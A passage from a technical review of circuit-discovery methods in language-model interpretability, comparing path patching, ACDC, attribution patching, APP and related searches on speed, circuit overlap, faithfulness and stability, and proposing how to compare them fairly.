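Xinhai Wang and colleagues expect smaller gains for EAP because it evaluates many edges together and would need high precision for all of them. Path patching looks better suited because, like ACDC, it changes one sender at a time. If path patching ran 4.8 times faster, as ACDC did, and APP separately reduced the number of tests by a factor of 2.9, the IOI search in GPT-2 small would run about 14 times faster. The main experiments use only ACDC, so they don't test this combination.

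The same study's results are less favourable to EAP than those of Syed and colleagues. On IOI, EAP scores 0.70 and ACDC scores 0.97. However, Atkinson and Prakash cite an average of 0.596 for ACDC, which is lower than either score. These scores seem to depend heavily on the implementation and settings, so they are weak evidence that one method is generally better than another.

### Measured times and the quality of the circuits

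Zheng, He and colleagues (2026), in *S3martCirc*, timed several methods on larger models. S3martCirc is their own method. It trains a mask for each head and neuron and at the same time classifies the selected ones by whether they transform information or mostly pass it on. These are the results for IOI in Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 1.7B:

| Method | Llama: time | Llama: components | Llama: accuracy lost | Qwen: time | Qwen: components | Qwen: accuracy lost |
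|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | 64,640 s | 13 | 59% | 187,664 s | 12 | 33% |
| Attribution patching | 1,129 s | 72 | 1.5% | 783 s | 29 | 0.5% |
| Attribution patching with integrated gradients | 12,344 s | 48 | 5.7% | 11,148 s | 35 | 0.3% |
| Edge Pruning, adapted to components | 11,646 s | 71 | 0% | 21,001 s | 46 | 0% |
| S3martCirc | 901 s | 35 | 69% | 1,048 s | 16 | 100% |
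| Random selection | 3 s | 62 | 0% | 2 s | 48 | 0% |

In Llama, activation patching took 18 hours and attribution patching took 19 minutes, making attribution patching 57 times faster. In Qwen it was 240 times faster, but Zheng and colleagues ran attribution patching on larger GPUs for that model, which inflates the difference. Integrated gradients took 11 times as long as plain attribution patching in Llama, which cancels much of the speedup.

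Judging by the columns for accuracy lost, the gradient methods save time but appear to find almost nothing useful. Corrupting the 72 components that attribution patching chose in Llama hardly affected the model, while corrupting the 13 that activation patching chose removed more than half of its accuracy.

However, this measure differs from restored performance, because Zheng and colleagues corrupt the circuit and leave the rest of the model intact. That tests whether the circuit is necessary for the task, not whether it is sufficient. In a model with backup heads, a circuit can be sufficient even though the model can still perform the task without it, so the low figures don't establish that the gradient circuits would fail Andersen and colleagues' test.

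The Edge Pruning results are another reason for caution. Edge Pruning does no better than random selection here, although Bhaskar and colleagues found that it produced the most faithful circuits on several tasks. Zheng and colleagues adapted it from edges to components, which may have made it much worse.

Results also varied a lot between runs. S3martCirc's average of 69% in Llama has a standard deviation of 42 points over three runs, which would fit two runs that removed nearly all of the model's accuracy and one that removed very little. The activation patching result in Qwen comes from a single run because of the time limit.

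### Gradient scores as a first stage for path patching

The gradient methods weaken the case for APP's pruning scores more than the case for searching in two stages. Nanda proposed using attribution patching to choose candidates, which researchers would then check with real patches. He argued that missing an important component in the first stage matters more than including an unimportant one. Syed and colleagues found that running ACDC on the edges EAP had kept recovered the docstring circuit better than EAP alone, and they recommended this order for future work. APP also narrows the candidates before patching, but it uses a different score to do so.

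Attribution patching needs a backward pass in addition to the runs Contrastive-FLAP uses, but this is tiny compared with the roughly 2,900 passes of the dense IOI search in GPT-2 small. A researcher choosing a first stage today has good reason to try attribution patching before either of APP's scores.

Pruning scores still have two possible advantages. They need only forward passes, which take less memory than a backward pass because they don't require storing every layer's activations. They may also help find some heads that gradient scores rank too low. In the saturation example, the activation changes by 12, so Contrastive-FLAP would give it a high score, while attribution patching gives it a score near zero. Merging a gradient list with a contrastive list might therefore work better than using either alone, for the same reason that APP merges its two lists.

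Andersen and colleagues cite EAP and EAP-IG but set them aside because those methods locate edges rather than components. Attribution patching can score heads directly, as Syed and colleagues point out, so a comparison is still possible. The main text of the APP paper doesn't include one, and neither Zheng and colleagues nor Senthil Kumar lists APP among the methods they test.

For IOI in GPT-2 small, a researcher could rank all the heads by attribution score, keep the top 54, and count how many of the dense circuit's 21 heads remain. APP's merged list, also 54 heads long, keeps 19 of them. Running path patching on both lists would then show whether the choice of first stage affects the final circuit's performance.

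Andersen and colleagues also suggest using their pruning step before other searches, such as ACDC. This would most help methods that run a separate test for each component or edge. It would help EAP little, since EAP already scores every edge in three passes.

### Retraining the model until its circuit is small

Circuit Condensation changes the model instead of searching it more efficiently. Senthil Kumar starts with all the edges and repeats these steps:

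1. Rank the remaining edges with EAP-IG and remove the lowest-scoring 30%.
2. Train a small set of added weights, called an adapter, so that the reduced network reproduces the original model's predictions.
3. Keep the cut if accuracy on the task falls by no more than five percentage points and the model's perplexity on other text rises by no more than 5%. Otherwise, undo it and try a cut half as large.

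The condensed circuits had fewer edges than EAP-IG's in 30 of 32 combinations of task and model, and were 8.1 times smaller on average. To test whether the retraining was responsible, Senthil Kumar ran the same procedure without it. The circuits were larger in 29 of the 32 cases, by an average factor of 7.4, so nearly all of the reduction came from changing the weights.

Path patching, EAP and Edge Pruning find the parts of an existing model that do a task. Condensation instead measures how few connections the task could use if the model were allowed to adjust. For IOI in GPT-2 small, the condensed circuit has 24 heads, 17 of which are among the 26 that Wang and colleagues identified. A comparable circuit from the unmodified model has 61 heads and includes 25 of the 26. The condensed circuit includes far fewer heads outside that list, but as an account of the original model it misses nine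 heads, including three of the eight backup name movers.

The retrained model stays close to the original in several respects. In the median run, the condensed circuit gave the same answer as the original model on 96.5% of test prompts, and EAP-IG had ranked most of the circuit's edges highly before retraining. But matching predictions don't guarantee the same internal computation, and perplexity on a separate set of text rose by a median of 9%.

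Small circuits also make it possible to test minimality strictly. Nineteen of the condensed circuits had 13 edges or fewer, so Senthil Kumar could test every subset of their edges. Eleven were subset-minimal, meaning they contained no smaller faithful circuit. The worst of the other eight had 12 edges when three would have been enough. The smallest comparable circuit from an unmodified model had 68 edges, far too many to test every subset.

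## What to conclude when two searches return different circuits

On average, APP's circuits contain about 64% of the heads in the dense circuits. This counts against APP only if the dense circuit is the right one. The two can differ because the dense circuit includes heads the task doesn't need, or because the model has several sets of heads that can each do the task.

### An example with two interchangeable heads

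Suppose a model has four heads, A to D, whose activations are 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. With $a$, $b$ and $c$ as the activations of A, B and C, let the logit difference be

$$y = 0.5 + 3c \cdot \max(a, b)$$

The task needs C and at least one of A and B, while D has no effect. The full model scores 3.5. Removing C, or removing both A and B, lowers the score to 0.5, which is 14% of the full model's score.

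| Explanation | Dense circuit | Fast circuit | Recall | Restored by fast circuit | Test that identifies it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The fast search missed a head | A, C | C | 50% | 14% | Adding A to the fast circuit raises it to 100% |
| The dense circuit has a surplus head | A, C, D | A, C | 67% | 100% | Removing D from the dense circuit leaves it at 100% |
| The model has two sufficient circuits | A, C | B, C | 50% | 100% | Removing A from the dense circuit lowers it to 14%, and putting B in A's place returns it to 100% |

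The fast search can have 50% recall whether it fails or finds a circuit as good as the reference. Measuring how much performance the circuit restores distinguishes these two outcomes, but distinguishing surplus heads from interchangeable ones requires removing heads or swapping them.

With larger circuits, it is useful to first run the model with only the heads that both circuits share. If these restore as much as either full circuit, the remaining heads are surplus. If they fail while both full circuits work, the remaining heads in one circuit can substitute for those in the other. The two gendered pronouns circuits in Qwen2.5-7B share only 60 heads, and a single run with just those 60 would help explain the difference.

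The search procedure also affects which of two interchangeable heads, A and B, is found. Path patching in the full model would find neither, but it would find B if pruning had already switched A off. The faster search on a pruned model can therefore find a useful head that the full-model search misses.

### Looking for different circuits on purpose

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched for circuits that do the same task with as few common edges as possible. Their method trains a mask over the edges, as Edge Pruning does, but sets everything outside the circuit to zero. After finding one circuit, $R$, they train a new mask with an added penalty for reusing its edges:

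$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{new}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{old}} + \frac{\lambda}{|E|} \sum_{e \in R} p_e$$

The old objective, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{old}}$, favours a circuit that does the task, has few edges and leaves the rest of the model unable to do it. In the penalty, $|E|$ is the number of edges in the model, $\lambda$ sets the penalty's strength, and $p_e$ is a number between 0 and 1 that rises with the probability that the mask keeps edge $e$.

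For IOI in GPT-2 small, this produced circuits of 1,158 and 1,289 edges. Both ranked the correct name above the wrong one on every test prompt, and the edges outside each circuit did no better than chance. The two circuits share 96 edges, which is 4.1% of the distinct edges across both (a common measure of overlap called the Jaccard index). Chen and colleagues call this close to chance, though random sets of these sizes would share about 46 edges, an overlap of 1.9%.

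Accuracy is a lenient requirement, because the correct name can score highest by any margin. The choice of requirement affects how much circuits vary. When Chen and colleagues ran Edge Pruning repeatedly with an objective that rewarded only the right answer, the least similar pair of IOI circuits overlapped by 6%. When the objective was to match the model's whole output distribution, the least similar pair overlapped by 34%.

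Circuits also varied when the search had no penalty for overlap. Two runs of the mask training that differed only in their random seed produced circuits that overlapped by 18.5% on IOI and by no more than 26.4% on any of the nine tasks. ACDC gave different circuits when Chen and colleagues shuffled the order of the heads within each layer, which is arbitrary. Those circuits averaged 353 edges, with 174 edges appearing in every run and 608 in at least one.

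APP returns heads, and components overlap much more than edges do. The two IOI circuits with 4.1% edge overlap have 64.2% component overlap. But each contains around 70% of the model's components, so random sets of the same sizes would overlap by about 54%. The path patching circuits for GPT-2 small are much sparser, so these percentages are not a good guide to how much two of those circuits should overlap.

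Chen and colleagues intersected many IOI circuits and trimmed the result to a circuit with three edges. They run from the input to the first MLP, from there to the value input of head 10.7, and from that head to the output. This circuit alone picks the right name 86.7% of the time. Head 10.7 is a negative name mover, a type of head that lowers the correct name's logit in the intact model. In the three-edge circuit, the head receives no information about where to attend. It probably spreads its attention evenly and lowers the repeated name's logit more because that name occurs twice. If so, the circuit gets the right answer in a way that the intact model does not.

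When Chen and colleagues banned all three edges, their search could not find an IOI circuit with more than 80% accuracy. After they separated the prompts by the order of the names, it found a sparse circuit above that accuracy for each order, still without the three edges.

They also offer a theoretical reason to expect many circuits. GPT-2 small has more than $10^{1900}$ possible sets of 1,000 edges. Suppose each edge adds at most $B$ to any output value, and two outputs count as equal if they fall in the same interval of width $\delta$. For circuits of $s$ edges and $D$ output values, two different circuits must give equal outputs if

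$$\binom{|E|}{s} > \left( \left\lceil \frac{2sB}{\delta} \right\rceil + 1 \right)^{D}$$

A stronger version of this condition guarantees a pair with low overlap. However, the counting argument shows only that two circuits agree with each other, which two useless circuits could also do. The proof separately assumes that the circuits' outputs stay close to the full model's and that edge effects add up linearly. The experiments on GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M are better evidence, although the IOI circuits in Pythia-160M reached only about 80% accuracy.

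### Whether different circuits compute different things

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tests whether differences in circuit structure reflect differences in computation. The task is a form of induction, so after "A B C D … A B C" the model should predict "D". The researchers drew the words from four bands, grouped by their frequency in the training data, and added a control that mixed the bands. They ran ACDC on three fresh samples of prompts per condition in five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

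To compare functions, they started with the edges that appeared in all five conditions and added those found in only one. They measured how much accuracy rose on that condition and on the others. The last column below gives the average gain on the other conditions as a share of the gain on the condition where the added edges were found.

| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Gain that carries over |
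|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 79.5% | 76.3% | 81% |
| Pythia-160M | 58.9% | 55.7% | 93% |
| Pythia-410M | 44.6% | 43.0% | 96% |
| Pythia-1B | 47.8% | 46.5% | 94% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 38.5% | 36.6% | 97% |

In the largest model, repeating the search on new prompts of the same kind gives an overlap of only 38.5%. Changing the word frequencies lowers this by about two percentage points. A fast search that overlapped with one of these circuits by 37% would therefore be about as close to it as another run of the slow search, even though 37% is far below the ideal of 100%.

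The circuits nevertheless work on each other's prompts. On prompts from another sample of the same band, a circuit's accuracy averaged between 99.0% and 101.7% of its accuracy on its own sample. When the researchers swapped internal states between prompts from different bands, the output of the four larger models followed the transplanted state at least 94% of the time, almost exactly as often as when both prompts came from the same band.

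To check that these tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on the first token, either copying an answer from the prompt or recalling it from a memorised table. They first confirmed in six models that the two rules used different components. Circuits for the two rules overlapped by 21%, compared with 79% for repeated searches on the same rule, and edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

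The study compares circuits edge by edge, which affects how its results apply to APP. When the researchers kept every outgoing edge of each selected component, the accuracy of the edges common to all conditions rose from 12–62% to 51–99%. Andersen and colleagues also keep everything a selected head writes when they measure restored performance. Two lists of heads may therefore both score well without showing which connections produce the performance.

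### Moving circuits between variants of a task

Changing how common the words are leaves the rule and the sentence structure the same. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, made larger changes to four tasks, varying the syntax, the number of items or the subject matter. One of the tasks was entity binding, in which the model reads which object is in which box and must recall one of them. They used EAP-IG to find a circuit for each variant and tested it on the other variants, in GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

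The faithfulness score is 1 if the circuit matches the full model and 0 if it does no better than a model with every component corrupted. A transfer counted as a failure only if the loss exceeded the variation from resampling the test prompts.

| Task | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 pairs | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Arithmetic | 3 | 2 | 0 |
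| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |

Only 43 of the 136 pairs transferred in both directions. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit for recalling the first object in the list scored 0.93 on its own prompts but 0.27 when the question was about the eighth object. Edge overlap predicted transfer poorly. Median overlap was 54% for pairs that transferred both ways, 55% for pairs that transferred one way, and 45% for pairs in which neither circuit transferred.

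A single circuit can also combine mechanisms. Rai and colleagues mixed arithmetic and entity binding prompts in equal numbers and ran one search in Llama-3.1-8B. The resulting circuit scored 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.70 on entity binding. The arithmetic circuit alone scored −0.17 on entity binding, and the entity binding circuit scored 0.12 on arithmetic. Of the mixed circuit's edges, 15% came only from the arithmetic circuit, 55% only from the entity binding circuit and 28% from both.

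This could affect a comparison on IOI, where GPT-2 seems to handle the two orders of the names differently. If the dense circuit combines the parts for both orders, a fast search might recover one part well and miss the other. Measuring restored performance separately for each order would reveal the missing part, which average recall would hide.

### Circuits that serve every task

High overlap can mislead as well. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) asked whether circuits are consistent across examples of one task and specific to that task. They used six tasks and five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. For each example, they selected the top-scoring 10% of heads and MLPs, then kept those selected in at least half of the examples.

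The task circuits found with EAP-IG were consistent, covering a median of 89% of each example's circuit, but they weren't specific to their task. Disabling a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on held-out prompts by only 0.7 percentage points more than disabling another task's circuit. Circuits made of individual MLP neurons were more specific, with a gap of 29.4 points, but the task circuit covered only 3.9% of each example's circuit.

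Li and Subramani also ran relevance patching, which replaces EAP-IG's gradients with a different signal passed backwards through the model. The two methods' circuits for the same task overlapped by an average of 23%, while EAP-IG's circuits for different tasks overlapped by 56%. A circuit's make-up therefore depended more on the method than on the task.

Much of the overlap between tasks comes from MLPs, which made up 14 of the 17 components that all six tasks shared in Llama-3.2-3B. Circuits made only of attention heads may be more specific to their tasks. Still, agreement between APP and the dense search is good evidence only if it clearly exceeds the agreement between circuits for unrelated tasks.

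### Faithfulness as a ranking

Since overlap depends so much on the method and the sample, researchers could drop the reference circuit and prefer the more faithful of two circuits. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests how well that works. The researchers started from known circuits and made rivals of equal size by swapping between one component and 75% of the components for ones outside the circuit. Four of the tasks use pretrained models with published circuits, including Wang and colleagues' IOI circuit, and ten use small models built to contain a known mechanism.

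Each circuit received two scores. Its faithfulness, $F$, measures how close its output distribution is to the intact model's on 100 prompts. The other score, $Q$, is how often it gives the model's answer on 100 held-out prompts (or a valid year, in the greater-than task). Faithfulness misranks a better circuit $B$ and a worse circuit $W$ if

$$Q(B) > Q(W) \quad \text{but} \quad F(W) > F(B)$$

The rate depends on what replaces the activations outside the circuit when computing $F$. These are the results for pairs of altered circuits on the four published tasks:

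| Task | Activations from other prompts | Averages | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 6.1% | 24.7% | 19.5% |
| Greater-than | 4.4% | 6.2% | 53.4% |
| Docstring | 5.6% | 12.7% | 18.6% |
| Acronym | 7.8% | 20.2% | 33.8% |

On greater-than, faithfulness measured by replacing activations with zeros ranks circuits no better than chance, which would be wrong about half the time. The circuits it wrongly preferred were 25.5 points worse on average. When the replacement activations came from other prompts, errors were rarer and the wrongly preferred circuits were 1.2 to 4.0 points worse. However, among circuits that EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and another edge-based method actually returned, the error rate with this replacement was between 13.2% and 24.4%.

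Geng and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the replacements, which give the heads in the circuit unusual inputs. A circuit can score well because it works on those inputs, even if it poorly describes what the intact model does. The three-edge IOI circuit may be an example. When Geng and colleagues restored some of the original signals, 96 of 100 wrong rankings reversed. But they had selected those 100 from persistent cases, so the result doesn't show how often the explanation applies.

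Their benchmark, $Q$, also comes from a circuit surrounded by activations from other prompts, so it doesn't directly measure the intact model's mechanism. Some misrankings may also occur because $F$ compares whole distributions while $Q$ counts only the top answer. A circuit can match the model's probabilities better overall and still choose the wrong answer more often when two answers are nearly tied.

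Andersen and colleagues use corrupted activations as replacements, which is most like the replacement method with the lowest error rates. Restored performance is therefore still useful for spotting a large failure, such as the 26-point deficit on gendered pronouns in Qwen2.5-0.5B. A lead of one or two points is much weaker evidence that one search found a better circuit.

### The case for stable circuits

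A model may have many sufficient circuits, but a researcher can still prefer one that doesn't depend on the choice of prompts. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) propose a way to find such circuits with any search method. They delete each prompt with probability $p_{\text{del}}$, run the search on what remains, and repeat this many times. They include a component in the circuit if it appears in more than a share $\tau$ of the runs, exclude it if it is absent from more than that share, and otherwise leave it undecided.

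Suppose someone then changes $r$ prompts in the dataset. This can affect a run only if the run keeps at least one of them, which happens with probability $1 - p_{\text{del}}^{\,r}$. A component's share of the votes can change by no more than that. A component that started above $\tau$ therefore keeps a majority as long as $\tau - (1 - p_{\text{del}}^{\,r}) \ge 0.5$, which gives

$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p_{\text{del}}} \right\rfloor$$

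With $\tau = 0.9$ and $p_{\text{del}} = 0.9$, the guarantee covers four changes to the prompt set, but each run uses only about ten of 100 prompts. Deleting half the prompts in each run instead would give no guarantee. The guarantee also doesn't cover a completely new sample, which would change all 100 prompts.

Anani and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2 small with EAP-IG, using three tasks (IOI, a harder version of IOI, and greater-than). The voted circuits needed up to 80% fewer edges at equal or better accuracy. In image classifiers (two ResNets and a vision transformer), accuracy on unusual images improved by up to 56% with up to 41% fewer neurons. These are the best cases, but they suggest that some of the components a single search returns are specific to its prompts and add little.

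A search can return the same circuit in every run even when another circuit would work just as well. If a task needs head C and either A or B, a search that deletes heads one at a time and always tests A before B will keep B in every run. If a search instead keeps A in half of the runs and B in the other half, voting across runs can drop both, leaving only C, which cannot do the task alone. In Pythia-1.4B, the edges that ACDC found in all five conditions recovered only 14% of the full circuits' accuracy, while the edges found in at least three conditions recovered almost all of it.

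Voting takes many searches, so it requires a lot of compute with path patching and benefits from a faster method. If APP cuts the compute for each search to about a third, a researcher can run searches on three samples of prompts with the compute of one dense search.

### Designing a fair comparison

To judge APP against the dense search, a researcher first needs to repeat the dense search on fresh prompts with the same thresholds and measure how much the resulting circuits overlap. For IOI in GPT-2 small, the APP and dense circuits each have 22 heads and share 18 of them, an overlap of 82%. If two dense runs also overlap by about 82%, there is no evidence that pruning changed the result. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* estimates that two to five samples per condition are enough to detect gaps of one to three points in its setting. Five dense IOI searches in Qwen2.5-7B would take about three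 days at the idealised speed used earlier, so the check is feasible even in the largest model.

As a baseline, circuits of 19 and 21 heads chosen at random from GPT-2 small would overlap by about 7%. Running path patching on random candidate lists would give a stricter baseline. Comparing against APP's circuits for other tasks would show how much of the observed overlap is specific to IOI.

The circuits should also be the same size, because a difference of a few heads can change the result. Andersen and colleagues' threshold sweeps for IOI in GPT-2 small already allow a rough comparison. When a search returned several circuits of the same size, the table gives the best one.

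| Heads | Dense search | APP | Closer to the full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 27% | 27% | Equal |
| 19 | 53% | 82% | APP |
| 27 (dense) and 28 (APP) | 106% | 84% | Dense search |
| 31 | 110% | 92% | APP |
| 46 (dense) and 44 (APP) | 111% | 92% | APP |

The dense search leads by 15 points when the chosen circuits, with 21 and 19 heads, are compared, but APP leads by 29 when both circuits have 19 heads. At 31 heads, the dense circuit restores more, but APP's is slightly closer to the model's behaviour. Comparing circuits over a range of sizes is therefore fairer than comparing two selected circuits.

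Researchers should select thresholds on one set of prompts and report results on another. Otherwise, the method with more candidates has an advantage. APP has nine merged lists as well as 16 threshold settings, so it has more chances to fit the particular prompts. The held-out set should include each variant of the task, such as both name orders, with a separate score for each.

Swap tests can then explain any remaining difference. APP's IOI circuit lacks three of the dense circuit's heads and has one extra. Testing it with all eight combinations of the missing heads added back, from none to all three, would show which heads account for the 15-point loss in performance. Pruning removed two of these heads and path patching rejected the third, so the same runs would also show which stage of APP caused the loss.
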